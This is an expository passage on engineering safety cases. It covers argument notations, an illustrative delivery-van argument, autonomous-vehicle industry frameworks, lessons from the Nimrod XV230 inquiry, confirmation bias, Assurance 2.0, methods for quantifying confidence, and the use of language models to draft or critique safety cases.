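GSN gives assumptions their own shape, so readers can find them quickly, whereas in CAE an assumption can appear in the same place as a test result. However, GSN makes the reasoning optional. An author can connect a goal directly to smaller goals without a strategy, and add a justification only where it seems useful. CAE calls for an argument wherever smaller claims support a larger one, often with substantial text. A GSN diagram of the van's stopping distance could therefore show the goal and the test report but omit the warrant that the track resembles the streets. Rushby warns that readers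 may then fill in different reasons.

Rushby also finds the meaning of GSN's context boxes unclear. Suppose a box labelled "operational design domain" is attached to the goal that the van is safe. The box might only define the term, or it might assert that the van will stay within that domain, which would need evidence. If the developer intends the definition and the regulator reads the assertion, each will think the other has dealt with the matter. Rushby proposes treating anything that needs to be true as an assumption or a premise, and keeping contexts for definitions.

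### Modules and patterns

No single person can write or maintain a large safety argument, so authors divide it into modules. The brake supplier might write a module whose top claim is that the brakes stop the van within 25 metres. The van's developer then refers to that claim with an away goal instead of repeating the supplier's argument. The developer thereby also asserts that the two modules' contexts and assumptions are consistent. If the supplier assumed a van of 2.5 tonnes and the loaded van weighs 3 tonnes, the diagram will look complete even though the claim does not apply. Rushby, writing in 2015, found no software tool that checked for such a mismatch.

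As with the off-the-shelf winch, the supplier of a component can show only that it "does what it says on the tin", as Bishop and colleagues put it, not that the whole system is safe. The developer still has to show that the component suits the van and does not interfere with anything else, for example by slowing down another program on the same computer.

An argument pattern is a template with blanks to fill in. One common pattern repeats the claim "the risk from {hazard} is controlled" for every hazard on a list. Under the GSN standard, whoever writes a pattern should describe its purpose, when it applies and what work remains after the blanks are filled in. Patterns have been published for many purposes, including machine-learning components. Rushby values them highly because good arguments are hard to write, but observes that the conditions for using a whole pattern are much harder to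 state than those for using a single block.

### An argument for the van

The following argument uses GSN's elements in indented text. It is far smaller than a real one, and all its figures are illustrative.

- **C1.** The van is acceptably safe for delivering parcels in the district.
  - *Context X1.* The operational design domain is the district's streets at any hour, at up to 50 km/h and without snow.
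  - *Context X2.* "Acceptably safe" means that injuries stay within an agreed limit. "Controlled" means that a hazard stays within its share of that limit, which is 60% for C2, 10% for C6 and 30% for C9.
  - *Assumption A1.* The three hazards below are the only ones that could injure anybody.
  - *Strategy S1.* Argue over each hazard in turn.
  - **C2.** The hazard of driving into a pedestrian is controlled.
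    - **C3.** The detector reports any pedestrian in view 40 metres ahead.
      - *Evidence E1.* Results on 20,000 marked images from the district.
    - **C4.** The software commands full braking within 0.3 seconds of the report.
      - *Evidence E2.* An analysis of the software's longest possible running time.
    - **C5.** From 50 km/h, the brakes stop the van within 25 metres of the command.
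      - *Assumption A2.* Every van has the type of tyre used in the tests.
      - *Evidence E3.* 200 stops on a wet track.
  - **C6.** The hazard of driving on in snow is controlled.
    - **C7.** The van recognises snowfall before the road becomes slippery.
      - *Evidence E4.* Sensor recordings from 30 snowfalls.
    - **C8.** The van then reaches a minimal risk condition.
      - *Evidence E5.* 500 simulated stops and 40 real ones.
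      - *Also relies on C5.*
  - **C9.** The hazard of braking without cause is controlled.
    - *Evidence E6.* A log of needless stops over 50,000 km with a safety driver on board.

Suppose the depot changes the type of tyre. Assumption A2 no longer holds, so C5 loses its support. C2 does too, because the van has to stop before it reaches the pedestrian. C8 also relies on the brakes, so it loses its support, as does C6, which depends on C8. C1 needs every hazard to be controlled, so it loses its support as well. Five of the nine claims are now unsupported, while C3, C4, C7 and C9 are unaffected. The five may still be true, since the new tyres may grip just as well, and the developer could restore support for all of them by repeating one set of tests.

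C9 depends on the tyres, although the tree shows no link between them. Tyres with more grip would let the van brake harder, so a driver behind it would have less time to react to a needless stop. The tree contains only the dependencies that the people who made it knew about and drew.

### Deductive and inductive steps

The step to C1 is deductively valid. If there are only three hazards, each stays within its share and the shares add up to 100%, injuries cannot exceed the limit. Part of the step to C2 is arithmetic. At 50 km/h the van covers 13.9 metres a second, so it travels 4.2 metres in the 0.3 seconds before braking. It then travels at most 25 metres before it stops, more than 10 metres short of a pedestrian who was standing 40 metres ahead.

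A step such as "the van passed its tests, so it will drive safely on the road" is inductive, because it makes the conclusion more probable without proving it. The table sorts the steps in the van's argument and lists what each leaves unproven.

| Step | Type | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| From C2, C6, C9 and A1 to C1 | Deductive | Whether there are other hazards |
| From C3, C4 and C5 to C2 | Deductive only for a pedestrian standing in view 40 metres ahead | People who step out closer to the van |
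| From C7 and C8 to C6 | Deductive only for snow that starts during a delivery | Snow already lying on a street when the van arrives |
| From E2 to C4 | Deductive if the analysts' model of the computer is correct | Whether the model is correct |
| From the other evidence to C3, C5, C7, C8 and C9 | Inductive | Whether the tests and recordings resemble what the van will meet |

The gap under C2 is dangerous because the van can hit a child even if C3 is true. A child who runs out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead was not in view at 40 metres. With the braking that C5 describes, the van could stop within 10 metres only if it were travelling at about 28 km/h or less. The argument needs another claim, supported by evidence, that the van slows down wherever parked vehicles hide the pavement. If the acceptance criterion were ALARP, the argument would also need a claim that no reasonably practicable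 precaution remains to be taken.

Assumption A1 is a bigger problem. If it is false, only C1 fails. The other eight claims still hold, but the van could injure people in ways that none of them cover, for instance when a cargo door swings open into a cycle lane. An example in the GSN standard contains a similar assumption, "All credible hazards have been identified", so an author can treat the hardest question as an assumption, the one type of box that needs no support. Rushby sees little logical difference between assumptions and other premises, because the conclusion depends on the truth of both. The van's developer should turn A1 into a claim supported by evidence, such as a record of who looked for hazards, what methods they used, and how often later incidents revealed new ones. The step from that evidence to the claim would still be inductive. GSN has a diamond symbol for claims that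 the author has not yet supported, but an author cannot use it to mark a branch that nobody has thought of.

### How developers divide the top claim

In July 2019 Uber's driverless car division, the Advanced Technologies Group, published a safety case framework, a general argument from which it could develop specific safety cases. One of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona the year before. Quartz's *Uber’s launched its safety case for self driving cars* reported that the company hoped the framework would become the industry standard. The framework's top claim was that Uber's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads", and a single structure below that claim covered hardware, software, testing, simulation and staff training.

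Safety engineers gave Uber's safety case framework a mixed reception. In a mailing list message titled *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, Martyn Thomas (2019) objected that Uber had published goals without saying how safe would be safe enough or what evidence would show it. He wanted to see one of the hardest goals, such as cybersecurity, worked out in detail. Bruce Hunter (2019), replying under the same title, welcomed the publication but noted that it lacked strategies and context. One goal relies on over-the-air software updates to shorten the time a vehicle is vulnerable to attack, but Hunter pointed out that an update can itself endanger the vehicle, so a measure that supports one claim may weaken another.

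The truck and car developer Aurora acquired ATG in 2021 and adopted its framework. Aurora divides almost the same top claim into five:

- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- Fail-safe: it is acceptably safe when it has faults and failures.
- Continuously improving: the company evaluates and resolves every identified safety issue that poses an unreasonable risk.
- Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in cases of reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
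- Trustworthy: the enterprise behind the vehicle can be trusted.

Three of these claims cover different situations the vehicle may be in, and the other two are about the company. The word "identified" in the third claim leaves the same gap as assumption A1 in the van's argument, because a company can resolve every issue it knows of and still have missed one.

Aurora has published the top four levels of its safety case framework, in a version dated January 2023. It adapts the framework into a separate safety case for each type of vehicle and operation, and says the full framework contains hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that the public version contains no evidence for its claims. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the claims are divided sensibly, but not whether any of them is true.

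The robotaxi company Waymo starts its safety argument from the goal of "absence of unreasonable risk" and divides the argument by three types of hazard (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*). Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by the position of a sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from everything else about running the service, such as an intruder getting into the vehicle. The types overlap, and Waymo chose them partly because they suited the way its teams divide their work. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards.

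Below this division, the argument is organized by Waymo's testing methods. For each method, Waymo makes one claim that the acceptance criterion is reasonable and another that the method provides credible evidence of meeting it. One method compares how well Waymo's software and a model of a human driver avoid collisions. It covers only conflicts that other road users start, so Waymo needs other methods for conflicts that its own vehicles start.

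Waymo sets out its claims in a table rather than a tree, with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. The last two columns are meant to combat confirmation bias. In the counter-argument column, authors must explain why they rejected the alternatives, which brings back something like Toulmin's rebuttal. Waymo's paper, published in a 2026 volume of the *Journal of Safety Research*, describes the method but does not contain the safety case.

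### Structures meant for everyone

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) offers a template that any developer can adapt. Its top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain. Three claims support it. "Live It Right" is about the organisation and its safety culture, "Engineer It Right" is about design and testing, and "Operate It Right" is about hazards that come to light in service. "Operate It Right" depends in turn on claims that the operator applies precautions such as route restrictions and maintenance, and that the engineers' estimates of how often things go wrong match what happens on the road.

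Wagner and Carlan argue that other companies' structures fit into theirs. They place Aurora's "proficient", "fail-safe" and "resilient" claims under engineering, its continuous improvement claim under operation and its trustworthiness claim under "Live It Right". Waymo's first two layers fit under engineering and its third under operation. This is only weak support for the template, because nearly anything fits under a claim as broad as "we engineered it right".

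Their company, Edge Case Research, made the first nine levels of the argument public but kept its evidence templates private. The framework did not yet cover cybersecurity. In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) reports using the framework as a reference when assessing the safety cases of several developers. The abstract does not name them.

Loba and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD, criticise existing frameworks for not explaining why they have the structure they have. They therefore began with ten requirements, eight from published work and two from their own experience with people who write and assess safety cases. The resulting structure has four main parts:

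- The context argument explains the vehicle, its use and the company's vocabulary to outsiders.
- The product argument claims that the vehicle itself poses no unreasonable risk.
- The process argument claims that the organisation is capable of developing such a vehicle, and covers compliance with laws and standards.
- The soundness argument explains how the authors dealt with uncertainty in the argument itself.

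Separating product from process is useful because an excellent process can still produce a dangerous vehicle. Kelly notes that engineers typically regard process arguments as the weaker kind. In the van's tree, every claim from C2 down is about the product, so a full case would need another branch about the developer. Loba and colleagues' product argument combines statistics for the whole fleet with an assessment of particular scenarios, and treats known and unknown scenarios separately. The team built a detailed GSN model for driverless trucks travelling between logistics centres, but the paper presents only its outline.

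*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. Its top claim is that a driverless truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its operational design domain, for instance in heavy snowfall. The template supplied claims that the truck correctly classifies the conditions around it and that it recognises when these are outside the permitted range, but no claim that it then carries out the manoeuvre to stop safely. The researchers added this claim and concluded that an omission of this kind means the template itself needs correcting.

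## What makes a safety case convincing, and how it can mislead its authors

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to write. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competently prepared safety case would have prevented the accident.

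### The Nimrod safety case

The fire began in a bay in the lower fuselage, next to a duct carrying very hot air. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during air-to-air refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and entered the bay through joints in the skin. If so, no part had failed. According to *MASSC*, the Ministry of Defence's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, the valve and the duct both worked as designed. The danger came from having them so close together, and a study limited to how each part might break would have missed it.

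The safety case also contained several false statements about the aircraft, which the same manual describes.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| Crews used the duct only to start the engines | The duct was routinely in use throughout flights, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
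| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |

Mechanics and aircrew could have corrected these errors. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

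The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary of what went wrong. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many there were. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. A fire caused by the duct was listed as hazard H73, which was both open and unclassified, so anyone who had looked it up before the sign-off would have seen that nobody had properly assessed it. The project team later classed the risk as "tolerable".

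Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. When a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, they did not take it as a warning. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the ministry was also distracted by heavy pressure on its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20% in five years.

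Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended that the ministry keep safety cases. He wanted it to rename them "risk cases", to draw attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the ministry to write them itself instead of paying contractors. Each aircraft type would have one short case covering its whole life, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role in writing it. The ministry's current policies still use the term "safety case", but in military aviation the senior person who answers for the risk of flying an aircraft is now also responsible for the argument that it is safe.

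Haddon-Cave's list of twelve common shortcomings in safety cases has had a wider readership, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has an appendix on it in its guide for inspectors. The shortcomings include excessive length, obscure language and equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards. He also criticised cases that argue a system is safe without examining what might make it unsafe, which he called self-fulfilling prophecies.

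### The objection from confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases on this ground. Her main paper is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). The argument has four steps:

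1. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is safe.
2. The case they write therefore contains plenty of support for the system and few reasons for doubt.
3. Reviewers judge what is on the page and adopt the authors' view of the system.
4. Flaws that the authors missed are therefore likely to survive the review.

The Nimrod case supports the claim that a safety case can mislead its authors. The leak rate BAE Systems used was far too optimistic, even though the RAF's records of leaks were available. Because everybody believed the aircraft was safe, nobody had a reason to check. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

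The Nimrod accident is weaker evidence that a persuasive text can mislead reviewers, because the Nimrod's reviewers had hardly read the safety case. A food poisoning outbreak in Wales in 2005, which caused 157 cases and one death, is a closer example. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* describes the written hazard plan of the butcher responsible, which contained untrue statements and physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled. Health officers inspected the business and did not notice them.

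Some safety engineers doubt that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. In a mailing list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that a safety case leads the regulator to share the mindset of those presenting the evidence, when the regulator should act as their adversary. Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the American authorities would not then have the same problem. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in the work of assessors under safety case regimes.

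Ladkin's question is fair, because a company that fills in a compliance checklist also wants to pass. But somebody else wrote the checklist, whereas an applicant writing a safety case largely chooses the questions and can leave one out without noticing. The objection is therefore strongest for new technology, which has no established list of questions to compare the case with.

A related complaint is that safety cases use up effort. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of York's safety research group accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. They reject some other criticisms because these rest on false premises, such as the idea that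 companies only write safety cases at the end of development.

### Replies to the objection

People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Defence Standard 00-56 requires them to look for counter-evidence as well, although they hope not to find any.

Independent challengers address the worry about reviewers. In an article that Haddon-Cave thought should be compulsory reading, Tim Kelly warned that organisations often train people to write safety cases but not to criticise them. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case suggests that formal independence achieves little by itself. Challengers also need time, expertise and access to the machine. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. An auditor of the delivery van's safety case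 could avoid this by spending a morning in the depot comparing the vans with their description.

Writing the safety case during design weakens the motive for bias. Kelly describes the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after the design is final to argue that something "doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because ...". Suppose the van's developer discovers that a camera cannot see a small child beside the front wheel. Moving the camera on a drawing costs almost nothing, but once the company has built 40 vans, its engineers have a strong incentive to argue that children rarely stand there.

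This reply came too late for the Nimrod, whose design was more than 30 years old when work on the safety case began. For old systems, Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised against reconstructing the case that somebody should have written originally. They recommended looking for the hazards that most need attention now, and arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe.

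### Arguing by removing doubts

Another reply is eliminative argumentation, in which the authors list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or unsupported, and then try to remove each one. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers have always had such doubts but often deal with them only implicitly. The method requires them to write the doubts down, so a reviewer can see which ones they considered.

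*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater by what they attack. The examples below concern the claim that the van's brakes stop it from 50 km/h within 25 metres.

| Type | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A van on its delivery round needed 29 metres |
| Undermining | The evidence | The instrument that measured the test stops was faulty |
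| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The test track has better grip than the district's streets |

If the rebutting defeater is correct, the claim is false. If either of the others is correct, the claim may still be true, but the developer no longer has good grounds for it.

The authors then argue against each defeater and look for defeaters of their own answers. Suppose they answer the doubt about grip with friction measurements from 60 places in the district. A colleague objects that they took the measurements in July, when there were no wet leaves on the roads. The authors repeat them in November. The branch ends when nobody can find a reasonable doubt about the last answer.

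Such an argument also provides a simple measure of progress, called Baconian probability after Francis Bacon. If a team has identified ten defeaters and removed eight, it writes 8|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the measure does not define how much confidence grows with each defeater removed. A case at 9|10 may be worse than one at 5|10 if the remaining defeater is that the brakes fail in the rain. A team could also improve its score by inventing trivial defeaters and dismissing them.

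The method cannot remove a doubt that nobody has raised. In the Nimrod case, however, earlier incidents had already shown that the valve could spill fuel during refuelling and that the fuel could get back inside the fuselage. A team looking for reasons why the bay might catch fire would have had a good chance of finding records of those incidents, and a much better one if it had included mechanics.

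### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of the research institute SRI made the search for defeaters part of a broader method. They kept the claims, arguments and evidence of Adelard's notation but tightened the rules for using them. As far as possible, each step of reasoning should be deductive, so that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. Where they do not, the author adds a side claim that closes the gap. In the van's argument, the assumption that there are only three hazards would become a side claim, and the author would have to support it and search for defeaters to it.

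Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recommend judging the finished case from three perspectives. The positive perspective considers how well the evidence and argument support the top claim. The negative perspective considers the search for defeaters and the answers to them. The third considers residual doubts, which the case's authors could not remove and must openly accept as risks. For example, the developer might accept having few recordings of hail after estimating how often hail falls in the district and what a detector error would probably cause.

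They want the justification to be "indefeasible", a term from the philosophy of knowledge meaning that no new information would overturn the conclusion. Suppose an engineer believes that the van's brakes are good because a gauge shows normal pressure, and the brakes are in fact good. If the gauge has been stuck at that reading for a month, the engineer's belief is true but the justification is defeasible, because learning that the gauge was stuck would undermine it.

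Nobcan prove that a safety case meets this standard, because nobody can list all the information they do not have. In practice, meeting it means that competent people have searched thoroughly and can think of nothing that would change the decision. That judgment may be reasonable for a reactor on a fenced site, but it is harder to make for a van on a public street. Under Assurance 2.0, a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to an advanced AI model, points out that this is difficult in practice because new threats can appear after the system is in use. The paper therefore proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

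### Assurance 2.0 applied to self-driving cars

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, the driving system of the British company Wayve. One of the seven authors works for Wayve and the rest for the University of Warwick. In AV2.0 a single neural network, trained directly from data, does all the driving, so the authors could not divide the argument into perception, planning and control as they might have for an older design.

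They divided it by the development process instead. The top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, becomes the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, with a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. The argument then splits into three phases: setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after deployment. These contain 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage they examine the people, tools, methods, materials and surrounding organisation, five factors adapted from factory quality control. Each factor has its own claim and a second claim, about measurement, used to check the evidence for it. A full case therefore has at least 150 parts (15 stages, five factors per stage and two claims per factor), and they made spreadsheets to track them.

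In the published examples, the evidence for the claim that suitable people plan the tests consists of the résumés of the test manager, the project manager and the quality lead, and the measurement evidence is a report that each is suitably qualified. The evidence for the claim about requirements includes change logs, and the measurement evidence is an audit of them. These documents are worth checking, since incompetent testers produce worthless tests. But they concern the organisation, and a developer could have every document in order and still have a car that fails to detect cyclists.

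The hardest question is whether the requirements are complete, which the case asserts in a side claim. The published spreadsheets have columns for claims, evidence and measurement but none for defeaters, Assurance 2.0's main addition to the older notation. Chen and colleagues note that adding these doubts could make the diagram "massive". Haddon-Cave's complaint that readers cannot see the wood for the trees already applies to a case with 150 parts.

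### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator deciding about the van might reasonably ask how confident the developer is in the whole argument. Suppose the top claim depends on 20 smaller claims all being true, and the developer is 99% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

If the claims are not independent, the probability that they are all true depends on how their possible errors overlap. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, so the twenty 1% chances of error add up to 20% and the probability falls to 0.80. In the best case, the errors always occur together, for example because all 20 claims depend on the same sensor, and the probability stays at 0.99. To be sure of reaching 0.99 without knowing how the claims are related, the developer would need a probability of 0.9995 for each. If each claim had a probability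 of 0.95, the probability that all 20 are true would be 0.36 with independence and zero in the worst case.

A result of 0.82 means there is an 18% chance that at least one claim in the argument is false. The van may be safe even then, so 18% is not its chance of causing an accident.

Researchers have proposed several more elaborate methods, including Bayesian networks, in which each claim is a node with a probability that changes when evidence arrives. Suppose the developer is initially 90% sure that the brakes are good enough. Good brakes would pass the track tests 99% of the time, and inadequate ones 20% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the brakes are good enough is 0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.98. If inadequate brakes would pass 60% of the time, the probability is only about 0.94. A network can also represent a shared cause of error, such as a track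 that is unlike the streets, instead of assuming that errors are independent. But it requires many judgments, because a claim that depends on five others needs a probability for each of the 32 combinations of true and false.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. An assessor could assign 0.7 to "the brakes are good enough", 0.1 to "they are not" and 0.2 to "I don't know". The theory also has a rule for combining opinions, but the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that it can produce strange results when the opinions conflict. Suppose two analysts investigate why the van stopped at an empty junction. One gives 99% to a poster that looked like a person and 1% to a timing fault. The other gives 99% to dirt on the lens and 1% to the timing fault. The rule discards the explanations they disagree about and gives 100% to the timing fault, although both analysts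 thought it very unlikely.

Subjective logic similarly separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and can calculate them from counts of successes and failures. Under its usual formula, five successful braking tests and no failures give a belief of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.29. After 200 successes, belief is 0.99 and uncertainty is 0.01. This distinguishes a little evidence from a lot, which a single probability does not. However, the formula gives the 200th stop on the same dry track as much weight as a first stop on wet cobbles.

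Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. The inventors had usually offered one example with a plausible answer, instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples in which the techniques gave implausible answers. Averaging confidence values can give such an answer. If 19 of the van's 20 claims have a confidence of 0.99 and the developer knows that the last is false, the average is still 0.94.

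Assurance 2.0 avoids that error by having a case's authors check that the argument is logically sound before they estimate probabilities, so a claim they know to be false invalidates the case at the first step. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since proposed a method based on elementary probability, with different rules depending on how independent and diverse the smaller claims are. This answers the objection that people apply one formula to every argument. But Graydon and Holloway also wanted evidence from experiments and past systems, which a better formula does not provide. The result also still depends on someone's judgment that a claim deserves a probability of 0.99 and not 0.95.

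Practitioners seem to share these reservations. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. Their most common methods were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists, and they preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones. At most two mentioned Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that it was difficult to calculate a meaningful number for confidence, but that trying to do so helped to improve the case.

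Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025), from Waymo's safety staff, suggest a more modest kind of assessment in *Assessing a Safety Case*. They recommend checking each claim separately for procedural support, meaning that the company has specified a suitable process, and for implementation support, meaning that people followed it. For the van's brakes, the first would be a written test procedure and the second the test records. This shows assessors where a case is weak without requiring them to estimate the probability that the whole case is true.

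### Whether safety cases improve safety

The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is poor. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, argues that they work, citing the fact that the major accidents that used to recur in the North Sea ceased after operators had to write them. Like the fall in reportable accidents that Rushby cites, this is a before-and-after comparison. There was no control group, because the rules applied to every installation, and other reforms followed Piper Alpha at about the same time. Major accidents are also so rare that a decade without one could be partly luck.

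Other studies, like HSE's survey of offshore companies, collect opinions. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is based on interviews with nine practitioners, who generally found the cases useful for communicating safety arguments but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced staff. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins identify a 2017 study by Rinehart as the main investigation of effectiveness, which relied entirely on interviews and published literature that contained very little systematic empirical work. People who have spent years writing safety cases are likely to think well of them, so these studies show mainly that practitioners find the method useful.

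Researchers continue to propose new methods. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a classification of claims, arguments and evidence, along with reusable templates, and illustrates them with one government system for evaluating tenders. Such an illustration can show that engineers can use a template, but not that using it makes the resulting system safer.

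Better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and no manager would pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues also point out that the evidence for most other safety activities is no better. They think it very unlikely that a safety case has no effect, because it at least takes money away from something else. A safety case should therefore be compared with the best alternative use of that money, such as more testing or strict compliance with detailed standards. Habli and colleagues recommend observing how engineers work, then testing rival theories of how safety cases help or harm.

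One such theory is that writing the case forces engineers to understand their system. Wilkinson's offshore operator, who found pipework without shutdown valves while preparing a case, supports this theory. The theory also suggests that the Nimrod case failed because its authors worked from documents and learned little about the aircraft. If the theory is right, the benefit depends on who writes the case, which matters for any plan to automate the writing.

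### Language models as authors and critics

A language model can produce a long, well-organised argument in minutes, which would save a lot of work on a case with 150 parts. Sivakumar (2024) studied automatic generation for autonomous vehicles in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*. But if much of the benefit of a safety case comes from the engineers' own effort to understand the system, generating a draft may remove that benefit. It would also make it easier to produce the thick, plausible documents that Haddon-Cave complained about.

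Using a model to criticise a safety case seems less risky than using it to draft one, because an engineer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few minutes but may not notice an omission from a draft. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* reports an initial evaluation of how well the OpenAI model finds defeaters in arguments written in the notation of eliminative argumentation. The model handled the notation well and produced defeaters of various types. Newer models are far more capable, so this 2024 result probably understates what current models can do.

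Writing a plausible defeater is easier than finding a real flaw that human reviewers have missed. A stronger test would be to plant known errors in real safety cases and compare how many the model and experienced reviewers find. Any critic that has only the documents would still miss some errors. A model given the Nimrod case could have raised the question of whether the crew ever used the duct in flight, but somebody had to ask the crew to get the answer.

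In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, language models replaced the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which panel members estimate separately, see one another's reasons and then revise. The models estimated the probabilities of the lowest-level claims in the argument. Using models makes the estimates easier to repeat and records the reasons for them, but it does not make them accurate. Models trained on similar data may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different experience of the system.

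## A "given environment" that cannot be fully described

A safety case supports a conclusion only about "a given environment", however hard its developers look for defeaters. Streets, shipping lanes and battlefields are each an "open context", Loba and colleagues' term for an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable or liable to change.

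### Three gaps in the description

The description of the delivery van's operational design domain (ODD) omits some conditions because nobody thought of them. Suppose a removal firm is lowering a piano from a third-floor window, and it hangs a metre and a half above the road. A laser sensor that scans at bumper height would not detect it.

Other conditions are included in the description, but only vaguely. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot whose domain description includes walls and doors but not their materials, even though some sensors cannot detect a translucent wall. A shuttle bus's domain may include "people" without distinguishing children from adults. More detail helps only up to a point, because the combinations soon become unmanageable. Twenty features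 with three possible values each have about 3.5 billion combinations.

The third gap arises because the district changes over time. A description that was accurate in March may be wrong by October, after a hire company has put 300 electric scooters on the streets and a school has moved its entrance. Careful work before launch cannot prevent this, so the operator has to keep monitoring both the vans and the district while the vans are in service.

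ISO 34503 calls the conditions that a system may actually meet its "target operational domain". *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) notes that this domain is often broader than the ODD.

### The usual argument, in five premises

Developers usually deal with an endless environment by fencing off part of it. For the van, the argument runs as follows:

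1. The ODD describes the conditions that matter for safety.
2. The van is safe in all conditions inside the ODD.
3. The van notices when it is leaving the ODD.
4. It then reaches a minimal risk condition.
5. That condition is itself safe.

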